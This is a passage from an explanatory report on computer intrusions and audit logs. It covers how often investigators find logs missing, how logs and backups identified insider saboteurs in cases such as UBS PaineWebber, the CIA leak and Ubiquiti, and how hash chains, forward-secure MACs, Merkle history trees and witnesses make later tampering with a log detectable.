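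None of these intruders is known to have destroyed a record they had no rights over, which fits the working hypothesis. But these are only four cases, and there is little evidence of what exposed the intrusions involving the gateways and BRICKSTORM.

Several of the most useful records were kept for reasons other than security. Ericsson's exchanges made dumps for repairs and reported undelivered messages to keep customers satisfied. Prevelakis and Spinellis recall an example from 1986, when Clifford Stoll, who ran a network at a Californian laboratory, investigated a 75-cent accounting error. Stoll spent ten months tracking down the cause, a German programmer who was selling American military secrets to the Soviet Union. An intruder who cleans the security logs may overlook the accounting records or have no access to them.

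In both Athens and Washington, the record that would have exposed the intruder was an optional extra. Vodafone hadn't bought the program that would have listed the authorised taps, and few if any of Storm-0558's other victims had bought the licence for the log that exposed the group at the State Department. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers include a minimum standard of logging at no extra charge, but it also heard that few organisations analysed the log in detail and that smaller ones would struggle to do so.

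### How often investigators find logs missing

The security company Sophos publishes the most direct figures. Its *Cybercriminals Disabled or Wiped Out Logs in 82% of Attacks* (2023) found logs missing in nearly 42% of its cases from January 2022 to June 2023. Mukherjee's *Logs missing in 42% cyberattacks; small business most vulnerable* gives the total as 232 cases. The 82% in Sophos' title is a share of the cases with missing logs, so intruders had disabled or wiped logs in about 34% of all cases.

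*It takes two* (Shier, Gunn and Wood, 2025) reports that logs were missing in 47% of 413 Sophos cases from 2024. The logs were unavailable in 20%, intruders had cleared them in 17%, and the organisation hadn't kept them long enough in 7%. These three figures add up to 44%, close to the 47% total, so they are presumably shares of all cases. If so, intruders had cleared the logs in little more than a third of the cases with missing logs. The 17% is far below the 72% in the older survey that Ahmad and colleagues cite, although that survey asked analysts about their experience and Sophos counted cases.

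The drop from 34% to 17% doesn't show that intruders became less inclined to wipe logs, because the mix of cases also changed. All the earlier cases came from organisations that had called Sophos in after an attack. By 2024 the company had added cases from customers whose systems it already monitored, and these made up about 70% of the total. Logs were missing in 39% of the monitored cases and 66% of the others. Monitoring probably explains some of this difference, since it collects records and shortens the time an intruder has to destroy them. But organisations that pay for monitoring may also be better run in other ways.

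Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, 69% of them from monitored customers. Missing logs rank second among its miscellaneous findings, between weak login protection at 59% and unprotected systems at 29%, so their share lies between those two figures. The main reason was again that the logs were unavailable. Cases in which the organisation hadn't kept them long enough doubled, largely because many firewalls, the devices that filter network traffic, store only seven days of logs by default, and some only 24 hours.

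In 58% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to *M-Trends 2026*, the intruder had been present for more than a week before anyone noticed. In 38% it was more than 30 days, and in nearly 12% more than six months. A firewall that stored seven days of logs would have lost the start of most of these intrusions. The real figures may be higher, because investigators count from the earliest evidence they can find, so an intrusion seems shorter than it was if the first months of logs are gone.

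Missing logs limit what an investigator can conclude. In 42% of its latest cases, Sophos could tell that the intruder had used stolen or guessed credentials, but not how they got them. When it couldn't tell whether a ransomware gang had copied data, Sophos says a lack of firewall logs was usually part of the reason.

### Whose cases these are

Both companies report on their own customers. In Sophos' latest dataset, 84% of the cases came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, so its figures are weak evidence about large companies or government departments. Mandiant's clients tend to be richer. SecurityWeek points out that finance was the most frequent target in an earlier edition of Mandiant's report, with 17.4% of investigations against 9.3% for healthcare, partly because banks can more easily afford Mandiant. Mandiant gives the size of its 2025 sample as more than 500,000 hours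 of investigation, so it is hard to tell how many intrusions each percentage is based on.

The companies also leave out cases they can't explain. Sophos excluded incidents that its staff could not clarify sufficiently, and incidents with hardly any logs are especially likely to be among them, so its share of cases with missing logs may be too low. Among intrusions where Mandiant could identify how the intruder got in, it reports that 32% began with a software flaw.

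Investigators can count only the log wiping they recognise. An investigator who didn't know about the tool that Fox-IT studied would have counted an edited log as intact. An intruder can also switch logging off and then on again, according to a security executive quoted in SecurityWeek's *Why Hackers Love Logs*.

### Intrusions that nobody noticed

Every dataset of intrusions leaves out those that nobody discovered. Suppose that someone detects a fraction *d* of all intrusions, and that intruders wiped logs in a fraction *w* of the detected ones and *u* of the undetected ones. The true share of intrusions with wiped logs is then *dw* + (1 − *d*)*u*, but investigators can measure only *w*. With Sophos' 17% for *w*, the true share could be anywhere from 15% to 25% if *d* is 90%, and from 9% to 59% if *d* is 50%.

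The measured figure could be too high or too low. Wiping logs may help an intruder escape notice, which would make it more common among undetected intrusions. But wiping is also conspicuous, and an intruder with valid credentials may have nothing to wipe, as was the case with Storm-0558, so it could instead be less common among them.

Detection also depends on what the intruder wants. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, 52% of organisations discovered the intrusion themselves, 34% heard of it from an outsider such as the police, and 14% heard from the intruder, usually in a ransom note. An extortionist has to make contact to get paid, so even a victim with no logs will find out. Spies try to stay hidden, and the median espionage case that Mandiant investigated had lasted 122 days, compared with 14 days across all its cases. These figures exclude espionage that nobody detected.

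The same problem limits what single cases can teach. Prevelakis and Spinellis conclude from the Greek phone taps that it is almost impossible to hide secrets in somebody else's system, but they could only study an intrusion that had been discovered. The taps ran for more than five months before the faulty update, and on 11 February 2005 a routine software upgrade erased the intruders' programs from one of the exchanges. If the text messages had gone through, that exchange would have had no running copy of the programs after the upgrade, and nobody would have had a reason to search its old dumps.

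The Storm-0558 intrusions provide rare evidence about victims that don't detect an intrusion themselves. The group used one key everywhere, so Microsoft could search for every organisation whose mail the group had opened, including those that suspected nothing. The State Department noticed first, and Microsoft's investigation identified the other 21 victims. Only one of the 22 organisations is therefore known to have discovered the intrusion independently, compared with about half of those in Mandiant's data. However, this is a small sample from one unusually stealthy group, and Microsoft's warnings left the other victims little time to notice by themselves.

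## What survived when the intruder was the administrator?

An outside intruder has to gain administrator rights and then find the logs. An insider, meaning a current or former employee or contractor, may have those rights from the first day at work and may have set up the logging. Insiders are the hardest test of the working hypothesis because they can reach almost every place that might hold evidence, and they know which few they can't.

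Prosecutors have to establish that an act took place, which account carried it out and which person was using the account. A company recovering from a break-in can often manage without knowing the person. If a dozen people know an account's password, a database log may show that the account deleted a table, but not which of them was using it.

### Forty-nine cases of sabotage

*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents in which insiders sabotaged American organisations between 1996 and 2002. The study was a joint project of the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. Most of the organisations were in telecommunications and information technology, with some in government and banking. The researchers read investigative reports and court records, and interviewed people at 25 companies and 39 police or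 prosecutors' offices.

Employers gave 57% of the insiders administrator rights on hiring them, and gave another 33% other privileged access. However, 59% of the insiders no longer worked for the organisation when they attacked it, and 85% of those hired as administrators no longer legitimately held such rights. This means that fewer than one in ten insiders had been hired as administrators and still legitimately held those rights when they attacked. The study is therefore better evidence about former administrators who found a way back in than about current ones.

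About three quarters of the insiders tried to conceal their identity, their actions, or both. Some deleted or changed records, and others created unauthorised accounts or disguised their network address. Even so, system logs helped identify the insider in 70% of cases. The insider's own network address helped in 33%, phone records in 28%, a username in 24% and auditing procedures in 13%. Investigators often used several kinds of record, so these shares add up to more than 100%.

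Remote access logs were the most useful kind, contributing in 73% of the cases where logs identified someone. They typically record both an account and the network address it connected from. An investigator can take the address to an internet provider, whose customer records the insider has no rights over. Keeney and colleagues describe a former consultant who kept breaking into a network he had once set up. Investigators found his remote connections in the server's logs and used the provider's records to trace them to his home computer. Phone records probably mattered as much as they did because many people then connected by dialling in.

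These figures don't show how likely an organisation is to catch an insider. The researchers found their cases in news reports, court databases and Secret Service files, and 90% of the insiders faced criminal charges. Insiders who erased the logs and escaped are missing from the sample, just as undetected intrusions are missing from Mandiant's.

The study also leaves out theft. In the sabotage cases it covers, people usually noticed because data looked wrong or a system stopped working. A thief leaves the original data in place, so investigators may need a log to learn that anything happened.

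### Backup tapes at UBS PaineWebber

Roger Duronio looked after Unix computers at the stockbroker UBS PaineWebber in New Jersey. He expected a $50,000 bonus but received $32,500. According to Redmond Channel Partner (2006), he planted a logic bomb, malicious code that waits for a set time or event, on about 1,000 of the roughly 1,500 networked computers in the company's branches, then resigned.

The code was 50 to 70 lines long, according to a press report reproduced on the mailing list Information Security News. Prosecutors alleged that he designed it to delete every file on a computer at 9.30 on Monday mornings, as the stock market opened. They also alleged that he had put it on the backup servers, so that when staff restored files from tape, the code deleted them again.

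Such code can destroy a machine's logs along with everything else. But the government's forensic expert, Keith Jones, had evidence beyond what was left on the machines. In slides about the case, Belani and Jones (2007) list the evidence as 20 backup tapes from the relevant servers, another set of more than 70 tapes, a report by the security company that first responded, and logs from the VPN, the encrypted connection staff use to reach the network from outside.

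A backup tape made before the attack preserves the server as it was when the tape was made, including any malicious code already installed. Once the tape is out of the drive, no program on the server can change it. Duronio had administrator rights over the machines, but nothing suggests that he could rewrite tapes on a shelf. The copies of his code on the backup servers made recovery much harder for the company, which spent over $3.1 million on the clean-up, but an examiner could still read the tapes on a different computer.

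Some of the evidence that pointed to Duronio himself was financial. He had bought put options that would gain value if UBS's share price fell, and they expired in mid-March 2002. The government's investigation of the attack began on Monday 4 March. He lost $23,000 on the bet, which the US Department of Justice's *Disgruntled UBS PaineWebber Employee Charged with Allegedly Unleashing "Logic Bomb"* (2002) describes as a failed plan to drive down the share price.

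The options were evidence of motive, but they didn't show who wrote the code. The jury also heard Jones testify about the technical evidence for more than five days, according to Black Hat's *Smoke 'Em Out*. In July 2006 it convicted Duronio of computer fraud and securities fraud but acquitted him on two counts of mail fraud. He was sentenced to eight years.

### Deleted logs at the CIA

Joshua Schulte wrote software for the CIA. In 2017 WikiLeaks published a large collection of the agency's secrets, including how it broke into phones and tried to turn televisions into listening devices. The US Department of Justice calls the theft of those secrets the largest data breach in CIA history.

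Schulte's managers had revoked his administrator rights and warned him about granting them to himself again. But before they revoked the rights, he had secretly opened an administrator session on one of the servers, and it stayed open. On 20 April 2016, after other developers had left the office, he used it to restore his rights, break into the backups and copy the unit's entire archive of tools. He then returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files.

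Returning a system to an earlier saved state can remove records without anyone deleting them individually, because everything the system wrote after that state was saved disappears. Backups are not automatically safer than the original, since Schulte could open the CIA's backups with the rights he had given himself. The tapes in Duronio's case were useful because he couldn't change them.

Investigators must have had some surviving record of the deleted log files, because they were able to count them, but a count doesn't show what the files contained. In the trial transcript, which the Calyx Institute has put online, a lawyer tells the judge that the forensic expert would explain what this type of file normally records, "because the actual ones are gone". Such testimony can help a jury understand why someone would delete the files, but it can't establish which entries were in them.

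Schulte, who represented himself, used the gaps in the logs to defend himself. According to Courthouse News, he argued in his closing that logs from his CIA workstation showed no external drive connected, although he would have needed one to copy data from an offline server. He told the jury that prosecutors had no hard forensic evidence against him. A missing entry is weak evidence of innocence when the defendant is accused of deleting other logs, but it meant prosecutors had to explain how the data got out.

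Schulte's first trial ended with a hung jury, and a second jury convicted him in July 2022. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, the judge later found ample evidence for the espionage and hacking charges, but ruled that Schulte's false statements to investigators did not amount to obstruction of justice. In February 2024 the judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, mostly for the leak and partly for possessing child sexual abuse images. The judge said that "we will likely never know the full extent of the damage" (Fortune, 2024). Even perfect logs at the CIA would not have settled that, because the damage from the leak depends on what foreign governments and criminals did with the tools.

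### An hour of deletions

On 18 February 2025, a company in Washington fired the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter in an online meeting after discovering that Sohaib had a criminal record. The company supplied software to more than 45 US federal agencies and stored data for some of them. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) describes the rest of the day almost minute by minute.

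The company disabled Sohaib's account and remote connection at about 4.50 pm, and he tried to log in five minutes later and failed. Muneeb was still connected, and at 4.56 he blocked other users from changing a government database and then deleted it. By 5.52 he had deleted about 96 databases. At 4.59 he asked an AI tool how to clear the logs of the database servers, and at 5.44 he asked how to clear the event logs of a Windows server. Three days later, a co-conspirator reinstalled the operating systems on both brothers' work laptops.

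The indictment nevertheless gives times for what happened on Muneeb's laptop before this. He attached a USB drive at 6.22, copied about 1,805 files belonging to a federal agency within six minutes, and removed the drive at 6.31. Some record of these actions must have survived the reinstallation. The company's monitoring software may have sent the record to another machine, or the record may have been on the USB drive or in parts of the laptop's disk that the new system had not yet overwritten.

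The questions to the AI tool also became evidence. The indictment does not specify where investigators found them, but they could have come from one of Muneeb's devices or the provider's records. If the provider kept them, he could not have altered those records with his rights on his former employer's servers. The questions are useful mainly because they show intent. Server logs can disappear through a fault or a routine clean-up, but both explanations are unlikely when someone has asked how to clear logs just after deleting databases.

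The indictment also quotes a conversation. At 5.14 Sohaib remarked that the authorities would probably raid the place, and Muneeb replied that he would clean up. Some person or device must have preserved these words. They show that Sohaib was talking with his brother during the deletions, which no log of Muneeb's account could have shown.

Most of this comes from the charges, but much of the case has since been through court. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, and his sentencing is due on 16 December. The department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* reports that a jury convicted Sohaib on 7 May of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in a password and illegally possessing firearms. The court then scheduled his sentencing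 for 9 September, with a maximum of 21 years in prison.

A conspiracy charge made it easier to tie the acts to people, because it requires proof that the brothers agreed on a crime and acted on it, but not proof of who typed each command. The indictment attributes the database deletions to Muneeb, but the wiping of the laptops only to "a co-conspirator".

### Nickolas Sharp's home address

The account Nickolas Sharp used was little help in identifying him. Sharp was a senior developer at a wireless equipment maker, named as Ubiquiti in a news article republished by Vulners. His job gave him credentials for the company's servers at Amazon Web Services and GitHub, and in December 2020 he used them to download gigabytes of confidential data.

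According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*, Sharp altered log retention policies and renamed the files that recorded his sessions to make it look as if colleagues were responsible. Retention policies determine how long the cloud keeps logs before deleting them. Changing one is less conspicuous than clearing a log, because the cloud service routinely deletes the logs later. Some storage services let an organisation lock the retention period so that even an administrator can't shorten it.

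The company then put him on the team responding to the breach. While on that team, he posed as an anonymous hacker and sent a ransom note demanding 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million. When the company refused to pay, he published some of the stolen files. An insider on the response team may learn what investigators have found and can suggest where they look next, without altering any logs.

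Sharp used Surfshark, a commercial VPN service, to hide his location. A VPN relays traffic so that the destination records the VPN's IP address instead of the customer's. The US Department of Justice says that Sharp's home internet connection failed temporarily during the download, which exposed his home IP address. His computer presumably continued the download without the VPN once the connection returned. Investigators also traced a VPN connection to a Surfshark account bought with Sharp's PayPal account. In March 2021 the FBI searched his home and seized a laptop he had used for the theft.

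Sharp could change the company's retention settings and session files, but he had no administrator rights over PayPal, which fits the hypothesis. The exposed home address supports it less clearly, because it may have been recorded in the logs he was trying to get rid of. If so, the record survived because his tampering was incomplete. The outage was certainly luck.

None of these records proves by itself who was at the keyboard. A network address identifies an internet connection, which a whole household may share, and someone other than the account holder can use a PayPal account. Together with a laptop from Sharp's home, the records make other explanations much less likely.

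A few days after the search, Sharp posed as a whistleblower and prompted news stories that blamed an unknown hacker with root access to the company's Amazon accounts. The company's shares fell about 20%, a loss of more than $4 billion in market value. The story was believable because an employee and an outsider who stole that employee's credentials can leave identical entries in a cloud log. Sharp pleaded guilty in February 2023, so no jury weighed the evidence, and he received six years in prison.

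### Code with a name in it

Davis Lu, a developer at the manufacturer Eaton, planted code that crashed servers and deleted colleagues' profiles. He also wrote what the US Department of Justice calls a kill switch, which would lock out all users if his name disappeared from the company's account directory. When the company dismissed him on 9 September 2019 and disabled his credentials, thousands of users around the world lost access.

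Lu named the code "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", which is Microsoft's directory software. The name and the trigger both pointed to him, but a colleague could have chosen them to frame him, as Sharp tried to frame his colleagues. Other evidence makes this unlikely. According to Slashdot's *Dev Gets 4 Years For Creating Kill Switch On Ex-Employer's Systems*, Lu also deleted data to cover his tracks and researched how to gain more rights on a computer. He was sentenced to four years in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*.

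Evidence of the act, the account and the person came from different places in each case:

| Case | The act | The account | The person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duronio | Deleted files; backup tapes | VPN logs | Bonus dispute; bet against the share price |
| Schulte | Publication by WikiLeaks; signs of deleted logs | Administrator session he had opened in advance | Earlier warning; timing after colleagues had left |
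| Akhter brothers | About 96 missing databases | A connection the company had not closed | Conversation; questions to an AI tool; Muneeb's guilty plea |
| Sharp | Ransom note; stolen files published online | Credentials his job gave him | Home network address; PayPal account; laptop |
| Lu | Crashed servers; locked-out users | A switch tied to his own account | Names in the code; his research and deletions |

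None of the five is known to have destroyed a record that their administrator rights did not cover. This only modestly supports the hypothesis, because prosecutors bring cases when enough evidence has survived.

### Passwords that several people know

Shared credentials cause the most trouble when investigators try to link an account to a person. In the study by Keeney and colleagues, only 30% of the insiders used their own username and password. A third used someone else's, and a fifth used an account they had created without permission. In 15% of cases the insider used a shared account for administering systems or databases, and in 13% a company-wide account. Some used more than one kind of account. For most of these insiders, an accurate log would have linked the activity to the wrong person, a group or nobody.

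The list of suspects also grows over time when administrators share a password. If five administrators know it and two are replaced, seven people may know it. In 65% of the 26 cases for which the researchers had this information, the organisation had not changed the passwords of shared accounts when someone left. The same difficulty arises when several AI agents share one set of credentials.

One case in the study shows how such a login can keep an investigation from identifying the intruder. A developer lost his job shortly before Christmas, and three weeks later he logged in with a former colleague's username and password, defaced the company's web pages and emailed customers their own passwords. The company investigated but did not identify him. A month and a half later he got in again, reset every password on the network and changed 4,000 prices. Investigators eventually identified him,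 and he went to prison for five months.

When the username is misleading, investigators have to look for evidence of where the person was and what equipment they used. In 24% of the cases, examining the insider's home computer confirmed the identification. This requires a suspect whose home the police can search. Keeney and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations make every use of a shared administrator account traceable to an individual. One way is to have administrators log in under their own names first and to record who then uses the shared account. However, if those administrators can edit the record, it is no more reliable than any other log on their machines.

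## Can a machine keep a log that a later intruder cannot secretly rewrite?

Cryptography can make changes to earlier log entries detectable, but it can't stop an intruder with administrator rights from making them. The log can stay on the machine as long as someone keeps a short secret or a hash somewhere the intruder doesn't control.

### Hashes, chains and tags

A hash function turns data into a short number called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 256 bits, whether the input is one word or a whole disk. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover an input from its hash unless the input can be guessed.

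A hash chain applies this to a log. If *M*ᵢ is entry number *i*, the machine stores the hash *Y*ᵢ = H(*Y*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *M*ᵢ) with it, where ‖ means joining two pieces of data. *Y*₃ therefore depends on the first three entries, and a change to the first entry changes every hash after it.

A plain hash chain doesn't protect a log from an intruder who can edit it, because anyone can compute a hash. The intruder can change an entry and recompute the hashes from there on, and the chain is consistent again. The Windows checksums in the Fox-IT case failed for the same reason. The chain helps only if someone else already has one of the old hashes. An auditor who wrote down *Y*₃ yesterday can tell today if any of the first three entries has changed.

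A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag computed from a message and a secret key. An intruder without the key can only guess the right tag for an altered message. Zhao and colleagues use 64-bit tags, so each guess has about a 1 in 18 billion billion chance of being right.

MACs with a fixed key fail too, because the machine needs the key to make the tags. An intruder who controls the kernel can read the key from memory and make valid tags for altered entries, including entries from long before the break-in.

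### Erasing each key after use

The solution is to keep changing the key, so that an intruder never finds an old one. A log has forward security if someone who steals the current key cannot use it to forge earlier records. Bellare and Yee first defined this property for logs in a 1997 technical report and gave a later account in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001). In their design, the machine uses one key for all the entries in a period, then records the number of entries and changes the key.

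Schneier and Kelsey published a design in 1998 that changes the key after every entry. The machine and a trusted computer elsewhere first agree on a key *K*₁. For each entry, the machine then does the following:

1. It adds the entry to the hash chain: *Y*ᵢ = H(*Y*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *M*ᵢ).
2. It computes the tag *T*ᵢ = MAC(*K*ᵢ, *Y*ᵢ) and stores it with the entry.
3. It computes the next key, *K*ᵢ₊₁ = H(*K*ᵢ).
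4. It erases *K*ᵢ.

The trusted computer can compute every later key from *K*₁, so it can check every tag. An intruder finds only the current key and would have to run the hash function backwards to recover an earlier one.

The full design also encrypts each entry with a key derived from *K*ᵢ. An intruder then can't read what the machine recorded before the break-in, which makes it harder to choose entries to remove. The trusted computer can give an auditor the encryption keys for particular entries without letting the auditor forge tags.

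The scheme works only if the old keys are really gone. A snapshot of a virtual machine's memory contains the key in use at that moment, and anyone who obtains the snapshot can forge every entry from then on. Keys are also harder to erase from a solid-state drive than from memory, because such drives often write new data to a different place and leave the old data behind for a while. Someone who was already administrator when the log began can keep a copy of *K*₁. The scheme therefore protects much better against outsiders who break in later than against insiders such as Duronio, who had administrator rights as part of his job.

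### A log with four entries

Suppose a server logs the following events:

1. At 02:10, the web server's account starts an unfamiliar program.
2. At 02:11, that program crashes a system service.
3. At 02:12, the web server's account gains administrator rights.

The intruder takes control just after the third entry. The disk contains the three entries with their hashes and tags, and *K*₄ is in memory. The intruder can use *K*₄ to compute *K*₅ and all later keys, but not *K*₁, *K*₂ or *K*₃. Later, a verifier who has *K*₁ recomputes all the hashes and tags.

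| What the intruder does | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|
| Changes entry 2 and recomputes the hashes | Tags 2 and 3 are wrong |
| Deletes entry 2 and moves entry 3 up | The second tag is wrong, because it was made with *K*₃ instead of *K*₂ |
| Inserts a false entry between 1 and 2 | The second tag is wrong, because the intruder doesn't have *K*₂ |
| Replaces entry 3 with a harmless one | Tag 3 is wrong |
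| Deletes the whole log | The log is missing, although the verifier has its first key |
| Deletes entry 3 and writes nothing more | Two entries with correct tags |
| Adds a false entry 4 | Four entries with correct tags |

The false fourth entry passes the check because the intruder has the key for it. The third entry is protected only if the machine erased its key before the intruder took control. Otherwise, as Schneier and Kelsey note, the intruder can still forge or delete that entry.

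### Cutting off the end

An intruder who deletes entry 3 and does nothing else truncates the log, meaning they remove entries from its end. Each remaining entry still has a correct tag, and no tag covers the whole log, so checking the tags doesn't reveal the deletion. *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (Ma and Tsudik, 2008) points out that intruders want to delete the newest entries because those describe the break-in.

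If the intruder deletes everything after the second entry, nothing can be added to the log without exposing the deletion, because the third entry would need *K*₃, which the intruder lacks. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, a log that ends normally also has a closing entry, which the intruder can't forge without *K*₃ either. A verifier can therefore tell that the log stopped abnormally, but not whether it once had more entries, because a power cut just after the second entry would look the same.

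Ma and Tsudik also found a weakness in a shortcut for checking the log. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, an auditor who lacks the tag keys can recompute the hash chain and ask the trusted computer to check only the last tag, because the last hash depends on every entry. In the example, the intruder could change entry 2, recompute the chain, add a fourth entry and tag it correctly with *K*₄. Tags 2 and 3 would be wrong, but the auditor would accept the false log because the trusted computer had checked only the last tag. The trusted computer would find the change only when it checked every tag.

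Their remedy for truncation is to keep one tag for the entire log. With each new entry, the machine combines the old tag with the MAC of the new entry:

*μ*ᵢ = H(*μ*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ MAC(*K*ᵢ, *M*ᵢ))

The machine then erases the old tag, the separate MAC and the key. After three entries, the only tag left is *μ*₃. To pass off the first two entries as the complete log, the intruder would need *μ*₂, which the machine has erased and nobody can work out from *μ*₃.

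The machine keeps two such tags, each made with its own series of keys. Auditors get the first key of one series, which lets them check the log without contacting the trusted computer but would also let a dishonest auditor forge that tag. Only the trusted computer can check the other tag, which an auditor could not forge. With 256-bit hashes and tags, the older design adds 64 bytes to every entry, or 64 megabytes for a million entries, whereas the two tags stay the same small size however long the log becomes.

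In a second version, the machine signs entries with a private key that changes over time, and anyone can check the log with a public key. Nobody has to trust the auditors, but this version is slow. On the laptop Ma and Tsudik used, the fastest of three variants took 5.55 milliseconds per entry, or about 180 entries a second. Checking a log of 10,000 entries took 21 seconds with that variant and over five minutes with the slowest.

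If the entire log has a single tag, investigators can't tell from a failed check which entries are still genuine. Storing intermediate tags would help, but an intruder could then cut off the end of the log and use the stored tag that matches the shortened version.

Nitro, a logging system by Zhao and colleagues, solves this by periodically saving an encrypted copy of the current tag. The machine uses each encryption key once and then erases it. The intruder can't read the saved tag, so can't use it to hide a truncation. The investigator can recompute all the saved tags and look for the last one that matches. If the machine saves a tag every 1,000 entries and the intruder alters entry 7,500, the investigator can confirm that the first 7,000 are genuine.

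Zhao and colleagues tested this on two attacks from earlier studies, running each 20 times with an encrypted tag for every log entry. Nitro detected the tampering every time and correctly identified the unaltered entries. If an intruder also deletes those entries, there is nothing left to identify, so the researchers suggest combining the method with storage that does not allow changes.

### Proofs from a logger that nobody trusts

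Schemes that erase their keys assume that the machine can be trusted until someone takes it over. Crosby and Wallach drop this assumption in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, so their method can also detect tampering by an insider who runs the log server. After each new entry, the server signs and publishes a hash that depends on the entire log. Auditors collect these hashes and can later demand proof that the log is still consistent with them.

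A hash chain could provide such proofs, but they would be very long. To show that an entry belongs to a chain, the server has to supply a hash for every later entry. For a randomly chosen entry in a log of a million, that means half a million hashes on average, or 16 megabytes if each hash is 32 bytes.

Crosby and Wallach's history tree is based on the Merkle tree, an older way of combining hashes. The bottom row contains the hash of each log entry. The server hashes these in pairs to make the next row, and repeats this until only one hash is left. This last hash, called the root, changes if any entry is changed.

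In a tree of eight entries, the server can prove that entry 3 is present by sending the entry and three hashes. The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4, then with the hash that covers entries 1 and 2, and finally with the hash that covers entries 5 to 8. If the result matches the published root, entry 3 is in the log at the third position.

Each extra row doubles the number of entries the tree can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. A full tree with 20 rows above the entries' own hashes holds 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, entries, and a proof for one of them takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Crosby and Wallach give an upper limit of twice that, 40 hashes or 1,280 bytes, to allow for trees that are not full and for proofs that involve two versions of the tree. With a log of 80 million entries, their prototype needed about 3 kilobytes for a complete proof, where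 a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes.

The server can also use the history tree to prove that a newer version of the log only added entries to an older one. Suppose the server published one root after three entries and another after seven. It sends the auditor five hashes, which cover entries 1 and 2 together, entry 3, entry 4, entries 5 and 6 together, and entry 7. The auditor computes the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all five. If both match the published roots, the first three entries haven't changed. The auditor doesn't need to see the entries themselves.

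Proofs like these expose tampering only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach stress that if the operator knows nobody will ever check a particular published hash, the operator can tamper with the entries it covers. They therefore designed the tree to make checking efficient. The prototype added 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when signing was done elsewhere, and according to their slides it could answer more than 8,000 audit requests a second.

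The tree also lets an organisation delete old entries in a way that an auditor can check. Entries can carry a flag, such as "important", and each hash higher in the tree records whether any entry below it has the flag. When the server deletes a group of unimportant entries, it keeps the hash that covered them, so an auditor can confirm that none of them had the flag. Without this check, an investigator who finds a gap may be unable to tell routine deletion from tampering.

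### Making sure everyone sees the same log

A dishonest operator can keep two trees and show one to the auditor and the other to everyone else. Each tree passes every check, so nobody notices unless the two groups compare roots. Crosby and Wallach call this forking the log. To detect it, they require either that users pass the roots they receive to at least one honest auditor, or that the operator publish each root where all auditors will see the same one.

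Transparency logs apply these ideas in public. The best known are those of Certificate Transparency, a system that records the certificates websites use to prove their identity. If someone tricks a certificate company into issuing a certificate for a bank's website, the bank can find that certificate in the logs. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* describes Trillian, software that keeps such a log in a Merkle tree. According to Google's account of these logs, ordinary users can and should check that a particular record is included, which takes little data, while a small number of dedicated auditors download the whole log for the checks that require it.

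Witnesses make it harder to show different logs to different people. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last root it signed for a log. It signs a new root only after receiving proof that the new tree extends the old one. Users accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

The number of signatures users require determines how many witnesses a dishonest operator would have to corrupt. If there are *n* witnesses and users require *k* signatures, two conflicting roots need 2*k* signatures, so at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. With five witnesses, the operator needs at least one dishonest witness if users require three signatures, and at least three if they require four. But requiring more signatures also makes the log easier to disrupt. If users require four, they cannot accept any new root while two of the five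 witnesses are out of service.

The witnesses see only hashes, so a company could use them for an internal log without disclosing its entries. Schneier and Kelsey had already proposed a simple form of witnessing, in which two machines exchange their latest hashes and each records the other's in its own log. To rewrite one machine's log secretly, an intruder would then also have to tamper with the copy of its hash on the other machine.

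A server that produces thousands of entries a second can't publish a root for each one if the witnesses are on the other side of the world. If it publishes a root every minute, an intruder who takes over can still change the entries added since the last one, and the next root will cover the false version. Witnesses also can't tell whether an entry is true or whether the server left something out.

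### The gap before protection

A log entry has no tag or root to protect it until the machine computes one. Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Logging to the Danger Zone*, showed that earlier designs had overlooked this gap. On Linux, each new entry waits in a kernel buffer until the logging program collects it and sends it to be protected. The researchers measured a delay of 25 to 250 milliseconds, during which the entry has no tag.

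Paccagnella and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a complete break-in. They used one known flaw to run code on a server and another to gain administrator rights, then removed entries from the buffer before the logging program could collect them. The machine made 176 log entries describing the attack. An intruder can script such an attack in advance, so it may finish before the logging program catches up. According to *Faster Yet Safer* (Hoang, Wu and Yuan, 2022), the attack broke every secure logging system for Linux except the one Paccagnella and colleagues proposed in the paper that described the attack.

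That system, KennyLoggings, computes the tag inside the kernel as soon as the entry exists, before it enters the buffer. An intruder can still remove the entry from the buffer, but the verifier will find a tag missing. Computing the tag adds 340 nanoseconds, while the shortest delay the researchers measured was tens of thousands of times longer. The machine prepares keys in advance to save time.

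Paccagnella and colleagues report that programs that generate many log entries ran 8% to 11% slower with KennyLoggings than with unprotected logging. Individual operations could slow down more. Reading a single byte from a file took 20% to 48% longer than on unmodified Linux, depending on how many threads (parts of a program that run in parallel) were reading. Each entry needs the next key in the series, so the threads have to wait for one another.

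### What tamper-evident logging costs now

Hoang and colleagues' method computes a single tag for many entries, which saves space and speeds up checking. But their system and KennyLoggings both add cryptography to the standard Linux audit system, which was not designed for it. When Zhao and colleagues tested QuickLog2, the faster version of the Hoang design, it increased the test programs' processor time by between 16% and 895%. It also often crashed the machine in repeated tests with a simulated mail server. Hoang co-wrote both papers, so these results did not come only from competitors.

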